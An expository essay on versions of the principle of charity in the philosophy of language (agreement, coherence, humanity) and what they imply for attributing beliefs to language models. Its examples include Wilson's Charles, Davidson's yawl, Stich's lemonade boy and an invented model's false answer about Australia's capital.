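# Variants of the principle of charity and what they say about the beliefs of language models

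## What it takes to attribute a belief, and what a language model's false answer is

The principle of charity is a rule in the philosophy of language for working out what a speaker means and believes. An interpreter who follows it assumes that the speaker is in some respect reasonable or well informed, and prefers interpretations that fit this assumption. Philosophers who defend the principle think interpretation cannot begin without it, so they don't see it as a matter of kindness, as the name suggests. Some of them assume that most of the speaker's beliefs are true, others that the beliefs fit together, and others that the speaker's errors are ones we can explain.

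The choice seldom matters much with ordinary human speakers, but it matters more with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models write fluently on almost any subject and sometimes state falsehoods in the same tone as everything else. Whether a model believes what it has just written depends partly on facts about the model and partly on what an interpreter assumes before looking at those facts.

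### Why the evidence needs help

Much of the modern discussion goes back to the American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003). He starts from evidence that an interpreter can often gather without understanding a word: that a speaker holds a certain sentence true. People assert sentences, nod at them and act on them. But whether someone holds a sentence true depends on both what it means to them and what they believe about the world. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) calls holding a sentence true "the vector of two forces". Knowing that someone holds a sentence true does not tell you how much meaning and belief each contributed.

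Davidson imagines that a ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls look much alike. Both have two masts, and they differ in where the smaller mast stands. Your friend may mean the same thing by "yawl" as you do and have mistaken the ketch for a yawl. Or your friend may use "yawl" for the boats you call ketches, and have made no mistake about the boat. Both explanations fit the remark, but Davidson thinks the second is more plausible if your friend has good eyesight and a clear view.

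More observation alone does not settle whether your friend means something unusual by "yawl" or sees the boats wrongly. If your friend calls every passing ketch a "yawl" all summer, an unusual vocabulary seems almost certain, but a friend with a systematic fault of vision would say the same thing. We dismiss the fault of vision because we assume that people in good light mostly see what is in front of them. We make this assumption about the friend's beliefs before we have settled what the friend's words mean.

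In *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974), Davidson concludes that a theory of what someone's sentences mean has to specify some of their beliefs at the same time, and he takes decision theory, the formal study of choice, as a model. A woman who turns down a bet on a horse may doubt that it will win, or may not much want the money, so her refusal alone doesn't show how likely she thinks a win is or how much she values the prize. Decision theorists assume that her preferences are consistent in certain ways and then, given enough of her choices, solve for both quantities together. An interpreter of speech needs an assumption that serves a similar purpose. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, say that charity lets the interpreter break the circle of belief and meaning by holding belief constant and solving for meaning.

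### Radical interpretation

Friends who share a language don't notice most of this. To make it easier to see, philosophers imagine an interpreter who has no prior knowledge of what the speaker means, believes or wants. Davidson called this radical interpretation, in a 1973 essay of that name. He took the idea from his mentor W. V. Quine, who had imagined a linguist in the field hearing an unknown speaker say "Gavagai!" as a rabbit runs by. Davidson thought we face the same task with our neighbours, though we have more and better information about them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* quotes his remark that interpretation is "domestic as well as foreign".

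Davidson's own example in the 1973 essay is Kurt, who says "Es regnet". According to an exposition on The Philosophy Forum, *Davidson: Radical Interpretation*, the interpreter may not rely on Kurt's intentions, his beliefs or the meaning of his words, since those are what she wants to discover. She may use what anyone could observe: that Kurt belongs to a certain community of speakers, that he held the sentence true at a certain moment, and that it was raining near him at that moment. From many such observations she builds a theory that gives the conditions under which each sentence is true. For example, "Es regnet", as Kurt utters it at a time, is true if and only if it is raining near Kurt at that time.

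She can test the theory. If she had guessed that "Es regnet" means that the sun is out, she would soon find Kurt and his neighbours accepting it in a downpour, and she would drop the guess. But she would drop it only because she assumes they can tell rain from sunshine. Without that assumption, she could keep the bad translation and attribute false beliefs about the weather to the whole town.

David Lewis (1941–2001), another American philosopher, answered with a broader version of the problem. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines a man called Karl about whom we know every physical fact, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, his whole physical history, and what would have happened to him physically had things gone otherwise. The task is to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences from these facts. Nobody could do this in practice,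 but Lewis used the thought experiment to ask how the physical facts about a person determine the mental ones.

Lewis treated Davidson's problem as one part of his own, and doubted that anyone could solve it in isolation. He thought Davidson's procedure relied too much on language as evidence of belief and too little on other behaviour. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from all of his behaviour and the evidence he had encountered, and then the meanings of his words. In the first step, he treated speech like any other behaviour. In the *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he wrote that he had posed the problem too individualistically, as if Karl were the only one of his kind.

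In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher of mind David Chalmers (2025) points out that Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour as evidence, while Lewis's may also look inside the subject. Chalmers adds a version for computers, in which the interpreter works out a system's beliefs and goals from the computational facts about it. For a neural network, these facts include its structure, internal settings, momentary activity and history. The difference in permitted evidence matters for machines because researchers can have something close to complete knowledge of an artificial network, whereas such knowledge of Karl is a fiction.

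One experiment that Chalmers discusses illustrates what the inside view adds. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello. They then trained a probe, a small program that reads the network's internal activity, to detect whether a given square held a black tile. The probe worked, but this shows little by itself, since correlations are easy to find in a large network. However, if the activity is altered to correspond to a white tile on that square, the network's moves change to ones that suit a white tile. Chalmers takes this as a stronger case that the network represents the board. An interpreter who saw only the moves would have had a harder time showing it. But the inside view still requires a prior assumption about what a pattern of activity must do to count as a belief that the tile is black.

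### Interpretationism and quasi-belief

The discussion so far has been about how an interpreter could find out what someone believes. Interpretationism is a view about what it is to have a belief, namely to be correctly interpretable as having it. On this view, a good interpretation isn't evidence for some further fact about what someone really believes. If a chatbot's behaviour is correctly interpretable as that of something that believes Paris is in France, then the chatbot believes this, whatever it is made of.

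Many philosophers reject this view. Some hold that an inner state gets its content from what it carries information about, or from what normally causes it, so behaving the right way without the right inner states would not amount to belief. Chalmers, who calls the rejected view interpretivism, describes it as very controversial and writes that most philosophers do not think the right sort of behavioural interpretability is enough for belief.

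*What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* avoids the dispute by defining a second term. A system has a quasi-belief that something is so if its behaviour is interpretable as believing it, according to an appropriate interpretation scheme. Chalmers keeps the interpretationist's test but drops the claim that whatever passes it has a real belief. The blogger Congdon quotes the paper's admission that quasi-beliefs are "cheap": a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map, has a quasi-belief about the shape of the apartment. Congdon objects that the standard is too easy to meet, since even ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, could have a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. He adds that sooner or later someone has to decide whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief.

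It is fair to complain that the term "quasi-belief" leaves open whether a machine can believe anything, but it was meant to. It lets us ask which city a model takes to be the capital of Australia without first settling that question.

The words to watch in the definition are "an appropriate interpretation scheme". The different versions of charity are rival candidates for that scheme, and two schemes can assign different quasi-beliefs to the same behaviour. So the disagreement between them remains even for someone with no interest in whether the beliefs are real. The three candidates are these:

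- Under the agreement principle, which descends from Davidson, the interpreter chooses the interpretation on which most of the speaker's beliefs are true by the interpreter's own lights.
- Under the coherence principle, the interpreter chooses the interpretation on which the speaker's beliefs, desires and actions fit together best.
- Under the humanity principle, which comes from the philosopher Richard Grandy, the interpreter chooses the interpretation that leaves the fewest errors the interpreter cannot explain.

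In practice, philosophers combine these variants. Davidson allowed for explicable error in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, and Amoretti and colleagues note that he later divided charity into one strand about truth and another about rationality. Lewis's version allows for mistakes we would have made in Karl's place.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, developers collect an enormous amount of text and split it into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It then receives a penalty, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability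 of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The training software then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty. After trillions of repetitions, the network is very good at continuing text of almost any sort.

At this stage the model may continue a question with an answer or with more questions, since both occur in the training text. A second round of training turns it into an assistant. People or other models rate sample answers, and the developers adjust the weights so that highly rated kinds of answer become more probable. Raters prefer answers that are clear, helpful and, as far as they can tell, true. They cannot check everything, so an answer that contains a false statement can still get a good rating.

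When a user types a question, the network computes a probability for each possible next token. The software around it draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until the answer is complete. Many current systems also write out pages of intermediate steps, or search the web, before they reply. This material becomes part of the text, and the software continues drawing tokens in the same way.

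Suppose, with invented figures, that after the words "The capital of Australia is" the network gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.70 and "Sydney" a probability of 0.25. If the software picks the next token in proportion to these probabilities, one reply in four names Sydney. If it always takes the most probable token, a setting developers can choose, the same network never names Sydney.

The 0.25 is the probability that the next token is "Sydney". It can differ widely from a credence, which here would be a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that Sydney is the capital. If the text so far is a story about a schoolboy who gets every geography question wrong, a good predictor should give "Sydney" a high probability because it is the wrong answer. The first round of training rewards probable text, and truth matters only to the extent that it makes some continuations more probable than others. Whether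 and when an interpreter may treat token probabilities as credences is itself a question about interpretation.

### Five readings of one false answer

A hallucination is a false or invented claim that a language model presents as fact. A made-up court case in a legal brief and a wrong date in a biography both count, but a short story written on request does not, since nobody presents it as fact. Some researchers use the word only for text that has no support in a document the model was supposed to summarize, whether or not the text is true. The definition here concerns only the claim and how the model presents it, and leaves open what the model believes, if anything.

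Take a case that any reader can check. A user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model replies, "The capital of Australia is Sydney." The capital is Canberra. (Current models seldom get this one wrong; the example is here because it is simple.) An interpreter could understand the reply in at least five ways:

- On the mistake reading, the model believes that Sydney is the capital and says what it believes.
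- On the misstatement reading, the model believes that Canberra is the capital, and "Sydney" came out anyway, perhaps through an unlucky draw.
- On the guess reading, the model has no settled belief about which city is the capital and produced a likely-looking one.
- On the reinterpretation reading, "capital" in the model's usage means a country's chief commercial city, and the reply is true.
- On the no-believer reading, a network produced a string of tokens, and the model is not the kind of thing that has beliefs, so there is nothing to be right or wrong about.

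The mistake and misstatement readings attribute opposite beliefs to the model based on the same sentence. An interpreter restricted to behaviour would need more of the model's outputs, such as its answers when someone repeats the question or asks which city the Australian parliament sits in. An interpreter who can also examine the model's internal states could search for one that tracks Canberra while the output names Sydney, much as the Othello probe tracked the tiles.

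The guess reading is easiest to state in credences. A believer has a credence near 1 that Sydney is the capital. A guesser might have 0.4 for Sydney, 0.35 for Canberra and 0.25 for Melbourne, and would say "Sydney" if pressed. No sharp line separates the two, and the wording of the reply may not help tell them apart. A person who is guessing will often add "I think", whereas a model can state a guess as flatly as it states the boiling point of water.

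Reinterpretation works here as it did with the ketch and the yawl. It makes the reply true by giving "capital" an odd meaning. This is easy to check, because a word keeps its meaning from one sentence to the next. A model that used "capital" to mean the chief commercial city should name New York for the United States and Istanbul for Turkey. If it names Washington and Ankara, the odd meaning makes one reply true but several others false.

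Unlike the other four readings, the no-believer reading concerns the model as a whole, so no pattern of answers about capitals can establish it alone. Someone who accepts it can still restate the others in terms of quasi-belief, and ask whether the model has a quasi-belief that Sydney is the capital or only produced a quasi-guess. Congdon prefers to say that models "predict" and "steer" instead of "believe" and "desire."

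Two readings may fit everything equally well. Davidson accepted this for cases like the yawl. When others think differently from us, he wrote, no general principle or appeal to evidence can force us to locate the difference in their beliefs rather than in their concepts. Lewis allowed that several compromises may be equally good when no interpretation satisfies every requirement. But if someone showed him two quite different interpretations of Karl that both met all the requirements perfectly, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the requirements.

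## Charles and Caesar: interpreting so that most beliefs come out true

The agreement principle began as a rule about names. In 1959 the philosopher N. L. Wilson asked how we could discover whom a person means by a name, and he invented a speaker called Charles to work the question through. Charles makes just five assertions containing the name "Caesar":

1. Caesar conquered Gaul.
2. Caesar crossed the Rubicon.
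3. Caesar was murdered on the Ides of March.
4. Caesar was addicted to the use of the ablative absolute.
5. Caesar was married to Boadicea.

The ablative absolute is a Latin construction, roughly like "the city having fallen, the army withdrew", and Julius Caesar used it often in his books. Boadicea, whom historians now usually call Boudica, led a revolt against the Romans in Britain about a century after his death.

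Under Wilson's rule, which he named the principle of charity, the interpreter picks the individual who makes the largest number of Charles's statements true. To do this, the interpreter checks the five assertions against each candidate. Three candidates are Julius Caesar, his great-nephew Augustus (who also bore the name Caesar), and Boadicea's actual husband, Prasutagus.

| Assertion | Julius Caesar | Augustus | Prasutagus |
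|---|---|---|---|
| conquered Gaul | true | false | false |
| crossed the Rubicon | true | true | false |
| was murdered on the Ides of March | true | false | false |
| was addicted to the ablative absolute | true | perhaps | false |
| was married to Boadicea | false | false | true |
| Total true | 4 | 2 at most | 1 |

Four of Charles's five remarks are true of Julius Caesar, more than of any other candidate, so Charles is talking about Julius Caesar and has one false belief about him. Counting the true remarks determines both whom the name refers to and which belief is false. If Charles meant Prasutagus, his remark about the marriage would be true, but the other four would be false.

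Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, argues that Wilson meant his rule as more than advice for guessing what Charles has in mind. Wilson offered it as part of an answer to the question of how words "hook up to things", so on Wilson's view Charles refers to Julius Caesar because Caesar satisfies more of Charles's assertions than anyone else does.

Jackman also separates two ideas that the phrase "most of the speaker's beliefs are true" conflates. Suppose someone has fifteen beliefs about Aristotle. Seven are true of a certain man, and no more than six are true of anybody else. On Wilson's rule, "Aristotle" refers to that man, though most of the speaker's beliefs about him are false. Wilson's rule selects the interpretation with the most true beliefs, while Davidson's main argument supports only the requirement that most of the beliefs be true.

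### From a translator's maxim to a condition of belief

Quine took up Wilson's principle in *Word and Object* (1960) while discussing translation from a wholly unfamiliar language. His maxim was that startlingly false assertions are "likely to turn on hidden differences of language", because "one's interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation." If a linguist uses a dictionary to translate a villager's sentence and gets "I sleep inside my soup", the dictionary is probably wrong about "soup" or "sleep".

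*A New Approach to Charity* quotes Quine's remark that we also do this with speakers of our own language. We usually take a neighbour's words to mean what we would mean by them, but we sometimes take "cool" or "square" in another sense because that makes the message less absurd.

As Jackman points out, Quine's maxim is a guide for finding out what words mean, whereas Wilson's rule was supposed to state what fixes their meaning. The maxim is also narrower, since it concerns only startling falsehoods. Charles's remark about Boadicea is an ordinary confusion over dates, so a translator who follows Quine has no reason to look for a hidden meaning in it.

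Davidson made agreement a condition of having beliefs at all. *Truth and Meaning* (1967) describes a linguist who finds out which sentences a foreign speaker holds true and tries to pair them with sentences the linguist holds true. If no perfect fit exists, the remaining mismatches are the margin for error, whether the speaker's or the linguist's. The linguist must "maximize agreement", or risk making no sense of what the speaker is talking about. In 1973 Davidson wrote that disagreement and agreement alike are intelligible "only against a background of massive agreement". He concluded that if we cannot interpret a creature as having beliefs that are largely consistent and true by our standards, we have no reason to count it as having beliefs or as saying anything.

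He never set the argument out in numbered steps, but one can reconstruct it from passages that Bennett (1985), in *Critical notice of Davidson's Inquiries into Truth and Interpretation*, quotes at length, and from a phrase that Stoutland, in *Realism and Anti-Realism in Davidson's Philosophy of Language, II*, also picks out:

1. What a belief is about depends on its place among the believer's other beliefs.
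2. A belief can be about a thing only if the believer has a great many true beliefs about that thing. Davidson's phrase is "endless true beliefs about the subject matter".
3. To find someone wrong about a thing, an interpreter must attribute to them a belief about that thing.
4. An interpreter has only his own view of the world to tell him which of their beliefs are true.
5. So an interpreter can find someone wrong about a thing only if he agrees with them about much else concerning it.
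6. To have beliefs is to be interpretable as having them.
7. So a creature with which no interpreter could find wide agreement has no beliefs.

The example of Charles shows why the second step is tempting. If he adds that Caesar was a Greek, we count that as another mistake. But if he says that Caesar has eight legs, eats flies and lives behind the radiator, we conclude that he has a spider called Caesar, not that he is very wrong about a Roman general.

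Dresner (2011), in *The Principle of Charity and Intercultural Communication*, explains that most of the agreement is about trivial matters, such as that this is a table and that the cat is on it. Two people can disagree bitterly about God or justice while sharing thousands of such beliefs, and they need the shared beliefs to know what they disagree about.

Critics have attacked the argument mainly at two points. Bennett doubts that a belief needs a surrounding body of true beliefs in order to be about something. He suspects Davidson of assuming that a thought can be about a thing only by describing it, as "the thing that is F and G and H", an assumption Bennett rejects. The philosopher Saul Kripke had argued that we could still refer to the logician Gödel by "Gödel" even if everything we believed about him were false of him and true of somebody else. On this view, a name refers to its bearer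 because of the history of its use, whatever its users believe.

Jackman answers that we hold many beliefs we never state. One is that our memories and names trace back to the things they are about, and we would give up nearly everything else we believe about Gödel before we gave up that. This unstated belief outweighs all the others, so the rule still picks Gödel. This seems to me a good answer, but it makes the rule much harder to apply, because an interpreter can no longer just list what the speaker says and count how much of it is true.

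The other weak point is the step from being interpretable to having beliefs. As Dresner notes, if thoughts have their content before anybody communicates them, we have no reason to expect an interpreter to agree with most of them. Only an interpretationist has to accept that a creature with no interpreter has no beliefs. Being interpretable is enough for having quasi-beliefs by definition, so the dispute there is over whether an appropriate interpretation scheme has to aim at agreement.

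Bennett proposes a more modest use for the assumption. He thinks we should attribute an error only where we can explain it, and we can't explain a stranger's errors before we know something about the stranger's mind. So it is sensible to begin by assuming that there are none, though we may find less agreement as we go on.

### How to count, and by whose lights

Wilson could count true statements because Charles made only five, but beliefs are harder to count. In Jackman's example, anyone who believes that John has exactly three dogs is also committed to John's having more than one dog, more than two, fewer than four, fewer than five, and so on. If we count consequences, every belief brings an infinite number of others, and no interpretation makes more of them true than another does. Steve Fuller made this objection in 1988. According to Dresner, Davidson replied in 1999 that the talk of quantity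 was loose and gets its content from concrete cases, where people choose sensibly between interpretations without counting.

Jackman weights commitments instead of counting them. One commitment weighs more than another if the speaker would keep it and drop the other on learning that one of the two was false. The belief that John has exactly three dogs then weighs the same as all its infinitely many consequences together. Suppose a man regularly mistakes drips from air conditioners for rain. Simple counting would favor letting his word "rain" cover the drips, since more of his remarks about the weather would come out true. But he also believes that rain does not come out of air conditioners, and he would sooner admit a mistake than give that up. With weights, his word "rain" therefore doesn't cover the drips, and he is wrong when he calls them rain.

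Jackman concedes that the method can't always identify the belief that weighs most. A person might give up belief A to keep B, B to keep C, and C to keep A, in which case there is no fact about which weighs most. Jackman accepts that what the person means may be unsettled to the same degree.

A separate difficulty is that the interpreter decides what counts as true. An interpreter who wrongly thinks that Julius Caesar married Boadicea will count all five of Charles's statements as true. This interpreter still matches the name to the right man but misses Charles's mistake. Similarly, a user who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will take a model's correct answer, "Canberra", for an error. Davidson's words "foreign or domestic" show he knew that the interpreter might be wrong, but the agreement principle alone gives no way to tell which of the two is.

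Bennett adds that two parties whose beliefs are mostly false could understand each other perfectly well if they shared those beliefs. Davidson's answer was to imagine an interpreter who knows everything and who, like the rest of us, interprets by finding agreement. Whatever he and the speaker agree on is true, because he is never wrong. So if he can understand the speaker at all, most of the speaker's beliefs are true. Bennett accepts that this conclusion follows from the premises, but he thinks it counts against them, because it is hard to believe that an all-knowing interpreter must share most of the beliefs of everyone he understands.

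The same worry comes up between cultures, where critics accuse the charitable interpreter of finding only her own beliefs in other people. Dresner replies that the agreement Davidson asks for is mostly about ordinary things like cats and tables, which leaves plenty of room for difference. Dresner adds that an interpreter can ask what she would have believed in the other person's place, which brings her close to the humanity principle.

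Neither reply helps much with an example from Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett, which *A New Approach to Charity* describes. Hegel wrote that a moving thing is, at the same moment, here and not here. A charitable translator could look for senses of "and" and "not" that remove the contradiction. But Hegel used the German words in familiar ways, and he seems to have meant that motion is contradictory. Thagard and Nisbett think we fail to take him seriously if we explain the contradiction away. They would let an interpreter judge someone irrational based on an empirically justified account of what the person is doing, and they reject stricter rules that demand overwhelming evidence or forbid the judgement altogether.

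### From "maximize" to "optimize"

Davidson changed his wording in the 1970s. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* he wrote that we make the most sense of others when we interpret in a way that "optimizes agreement" and leaves room for explicable error.

This wording avoids two problems with "maximize." First, there is no largest number to reach, as the example of John's dogs shows. Second, an interpreter who maximizes would have to make speakers right even about things they had no way of knowing, which is the problem in Grandy's case of the man with the martini. Optimizing allows the interpreter to treat a speaker as wrong where anyone in the same position would be wrong.

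Davidson's move away from maximizing agreement is smaller than it looks. In a 1973 essay he still wrote of maximizing agreement, but he also said that an interpreter should accept intelligible error once the theory begins to take shape. In 1984, looking back over his essays, he wrote that understanding requires "the right sort of agreement".

This makes the principle more believable but less precise. Wilson's rule selects a candidate whenever one has a higher total than the rest. An interpreter looking for the right sort of agreement needs to know which sort is right. The argument from background agreement doesn't help with that, because it shows at most that the speaker's beliefs must be mostly true. Jackman objects that many interpretations could meet that standard, and that Davidson gives little or no reason for choosing the one that makes the most beliefs true.

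### Does the principle refute the sceptic too easily?

The sceptic about the external world asks how you know that you aren't dreaming, or otherwise so badly deceived that nearly all your beliefs are false. In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, McGinn (1986) argues against Davidson that if interpretation were charitable by its nature, so that most of anyone's beliefs had to be true, this worry would not even arise. You could dismiss it by noticing that you have beliefs. McGinn finds this absurd, since the worry plainly does arise, and he concludes that attributing beliefs does not require charity. He prefers a method in which the interpreter first works out what the speaker's perceptual experiences are and only then assigns beliefs and meanings.

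Davidson argued openly for this result, writing that massive error about the world is "simply unintelligible". He and McGinn largely agree about what follows from charity, but disagree about whether a theory of interpretation may have that consequence.

The philosopher Daniel Laurier sides with Davidson in discussing a rival theory by David Papineau, which tries to explain what beliefs are about by their purposes. Papineau claimed that his theory avoids what he considers charity's unacceptable limits on how far people can be wrong or differ from one another. Laurier distinguishes about half a dozen forms of the problem of radical interpretation and argues that Papineau's approach is not radically different from the charitable one. He thinks charity's consequences for error and disagreement are both unavoidable and acceptable. If he is right that they are unavoidable, McGinn's objection is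 much weaker, because dropping charity would not get rid of them.

I think the consequences are easier to accept than McGinn suggests. Even if most of your beliefs are guaranteed to be true, any particular one may still be false. The guarantee also depends on the omniscient interpreter, or something like him, to get from agreement to truth, and Bennett has given good reasons to doubt that step. A wrong answer from a chatbot is a single error, which the principle allows.

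### Ten answers from a language model

Suppose a user puts ten questions to a model and gets these answers, which are invented for the purpose:

1. Sydney has an opera house on its harbour.
2. The British founded Sydney in 1788.
3. Sydney stands on the coast.
4. Ferries run from the centre of Sydney to Manly.
5. The capital of New Zealand is Wellington.
6. The capital of Canada is Ottawa.
7. The capital of Turkey is Ankara.
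8. The capital of France is Paris.
9. The capital of Japan is Tokyo.
10. The capital of Australia is Sydney.

Nine are true and the last is false. An interpreter who follows Wilson can treat the model as another Charles and try different meanings for its words. Apart from the ordinary meanings, the obvious candidates are that "capital" means a country's chief commercial city and that "Sydney" is the model's name for Canberra.

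| Interpretation | Answers that come out true | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meanings | 1 to 9 | 9 |
| "Capital" means chief commercial city | 1 to 4, 8, 9, 10 | 7 |
| "Sydney" means Canberra | 5 to 10 | 6 |

The principle selects the ordinary meanings. If the model holds its tenth answer true, it has a false belief about Australia, which is the mistake reading.

An interpreter could make all ten answers true by taking "capital" to mean the seat of government in every country except Australia, and the chief commercial city there. A simple count of true answers favours this interpretation, so something else has to rule it out. Further questions about Australia will probably do so, because a model that says "Australia's government sits in its capital" would be wrong if "capital" there meant Sydney. Davidson also wanted the interpreter's theory to be reasonably simple, and a meaning with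 an exception for one country is not. The argument from background agreement also doesn't require all ten answers to be true, since nine is already plenty of agreement.

The reinterpretation would be more plausible if some of the other answers were different. Suppose the model had named Auckland, Toronto and Istanbul in answers 5 to 7. All ten answers would then be true on the commercial meaning, but only six on the ordinary meanings. By the principle of charity, the commercial meaning would be the better interpretation, and the model would have no false belief about Australia. If only one of those three answers had changed, each interpretation would make eight answers true. The interpreter would then need to ask about more countries, or find out which answers the model would give up when they conflict.

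Under Quine's maxim, a single answer can justify reinterpretation if it is odd enough. Many people think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so that answer isn't evidence that the model uses words differently from us. If the model had said that the capital of Australia is A, it would be silly to interpret this as a belief about a city, because the model would be talking about the capital letter.

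All of this assumes that the model holds its ten sentences true. Without that assumption, an interpreter could get a perfect score by saying that the model believes the capital is Canberra and merely produced the wrong word. With enough ingenuity, this misstatement reading could be used to explain away any error by any speaker. Jackman points out that charity in Wilson's sense cannot determine which sentences a speaker holds true, because it takes those sentences as its starting point.

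Bennett raised a related doubt about human speakers that is more pressing for models. He asks how, before we know what a sentence means, we could tell whether a speaker holds it true or finds it plausible or probable. His answer is that believers aim at truth, so we need evidence of how the sentence fits into what the speaker values. Such evidence is usually easy to find for people, because they act on their beliefs and mind being wrong. A language model first learns to produce probable text, so when it writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", an interpreter has to ask whether it holds the sentence true or has only produced a probable continuation.

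## The wrong change: interpreting so that beliefs fit together

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011, first published in 1981), Stich describes paying a boy for a glass of lemonade with a quarter (25 cents) and getting two cents too little in change. He says he would first assume that the boy isn't yet very good at mental arithmetic, rather than that the boy thinks quarters are worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him.

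An interpreter who aims at agreement can easily interpret the boy, who shares nearly all our beliefs about coins, lemonade and the street he lives on. He is harder to interpret under the coherence principle, because giving the wrong change doesn't fit with what he knows about money.

### The intentional stance

Stich used the example against the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), who thought we attribute beliefs by assuming that the believer is rational. Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. Someone who knows the program can work out the move from it. Someone with unlimited patience could trace the electricity through the circuits. Most people ask what a good move would be in that position and expect the computer to make it. Dennett called this last method the intentional stance, and anything whose behaviour we can usefully predict this way an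 intentional system.

Someone who takes the intentional stance makes no claim about how a system works inside. Dennett imagined a robot called Sally who acts just as a woman called Mary would, but whose program works quite differently from Mary's mind. From the intentional stance, Sally has all of Mary's beliefs. Lewis's interpreter could look inside and see that the two work differently, but Dennett didn't think this difference mattered for attributing beliefs.

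His main argument for assuming rationality appears in Fodor and Lepore's *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, a critical essay. Suppose we say that Karl believes the building is on fire and that the back stairs are the only way out. If we don't also expect him to conclude that he must take the back stairs to get out, we can't rule out that he will sit down and read the newspaper. We then can't use the two beliefs to predict what he will do.

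Dennett also argued that natural selection should favour creatures whose beliefs are mostly true and whose reasoning is mostly sound, so we can expect evolved creatures to be fairly rational. Stich replies that selection favours useful beliefs, and false ones are sometimes more useful. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then avoids every food that looks similar may have many false beliefs about food, but it is less likely to be poisoned. Fodor and Lepore add that if evolution makes our beliefs mostly true, we have to discover that they are and can't assume it before we start interpreting. The argument is weaker still for a language model. Its training is a kind of selection, but it favours probable text and then answers that people like, and the training text is full of people contradicting one another.

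### What does the boy believe?

Dennett (1981) answered Stich in *Making Sense of Ourselves* by taking up the boy's case. Although it is easy to say that the boy made a mistake, it is much harder to say exactly what he believed while he made it.

Stich gives no price, so suppose that a glass costs 12 cents. The boy owes 13 cents and hands over a dime and a penny, which make 11. If we asked him about each of the following separately, he would probably agree to all of them:

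- I gave this customer the right change.
- A glass costs 12 cents, and the customer gave me a quarter.
- A quarter is worth 25 cents, a dime 10 and a penny 1.
- I gave back a dime and a penny.
- 25 minus 12 is 13.
- 10 plus 1 is 11.

These can't all be true. An interpreter who wants the boy's beliefs to be consistent has to change the list, and every change causes a problem elsewhere.

| Change to the list | How it explains the 11 cents | What it fails to fit |
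|---|---|---|
| He thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents | 23 minus 12 is 11 | He would want 25 pennies for a quarter |
| He thinks 25 minus 12 is 11 | 11 cents is then the right change | He would say that 12 and 11 make 23 |
| He thinks a glass costs 14 cents | 25 minus 14 is 11 | He wrote "12 cents" on his sign |
| He thinks he gave back a dime and three pennies | 10 plus 3 is 13 | He has just picked out two coins, not four |
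| He knows he is two cents short | He wants to keep the money | He apologizes and pays up when someone points it out |

Each change could be correct for some boy. A boy who really thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents would keep making the same mistake, so we could soon find out. The hard case is an ordinary boy who would do everything in the right-hand column.

In a passage that Stich quotes, Dennett had already concluded that when people's avowed beliefs conflict, there is "no coherent intentional description of such an impasse". We then have to stop treating the person as a rational agent, at least for the moment, and explain what happened by how they work, as we might explain a fault in a calculator. We could say that the boy lost track of a number halfway through the subtraction.

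Stich thinks this conclusion depends on using "intentional description" in two senses. If the phrase means a description of a perfectly rational system, then by definition it can't include a mistake in reasoning. If it means the ordinary description of people in terms of beliefs and desires, Dennett is wrong, because every day we coherently describe people who have miscalculated their bank balance.

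Stich is right about what we ordinarily do. We still say that the boy knows what a quarter is worth and wants to be honest, despite the two missing cents. But "he is bad at sums" doesn't settle whether he believed, as he held out the coins, that 25 minus 12 is 11. Perhaps the question has no answer. The coherence principle can allow for this if the interpreter looks for the best available fit rather than a perfect one. According to *Atribución de intencionalidad y racionalidad*, a critical study of Dennett's programme, he recommended starting from perfect rationality and revising downward as the case requires.

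Some mistakes are too common to treat as lapses. In connection with this dispute, Datteri (2026) mentions one that people make in the selection task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they need to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but most people choose E and 4, or E alone. A charitable interpreter might suggest that they took the rule to work in both directions, so that an even number also guarantees a vowel. But then they should have turned over all four cards, so the usual answers are wrong on either reading.

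### Consistency and its limits

The interpreter must also choose how much coherence to require. The weakest version of the coherence principle concerns only logic, and the interpreter avoids attributing beliefs that can't all be true together. Davidson's "principle of coherence" in *Three Varieties of Knowledge* (1991) is close to this version. Under it, the interpreter looks for only "a degree" of logical consistency in the speaker's thought, which allows for cases like the boy's.

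Fodor and Lepore distinguish this from closure, the much stronger requirement that a speaker believes everything that follows from what they believe. Stich shows why closure is too strong with the example of Oscar, an engineer whose job is to stop dangerous operations at a factory. The data on Oscar's desk logically entail an equation that any competent engineer would recognize as a sign of trouble. He doesn't stop the operation, and there is an explosion. Six months later, a professor proves the theorem needed to get from the data to the equation. An interpreter who insisted on closure would have to say that Oscar believed the equation all along, and a board of inquiry might punish him for ignoring it.

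Fodor and Lepore also doubt that people must be perfectly rational for us to predict what they will do. If people drew the obvious conclusion from their beliefs only 87 percent of the time, it would still be useful to know what they believe. We can often predict failures of reasoning too. Some chess players fall again and again for the knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. We can expect such a player to fall for the next one without knowing what is wrong with his planning.

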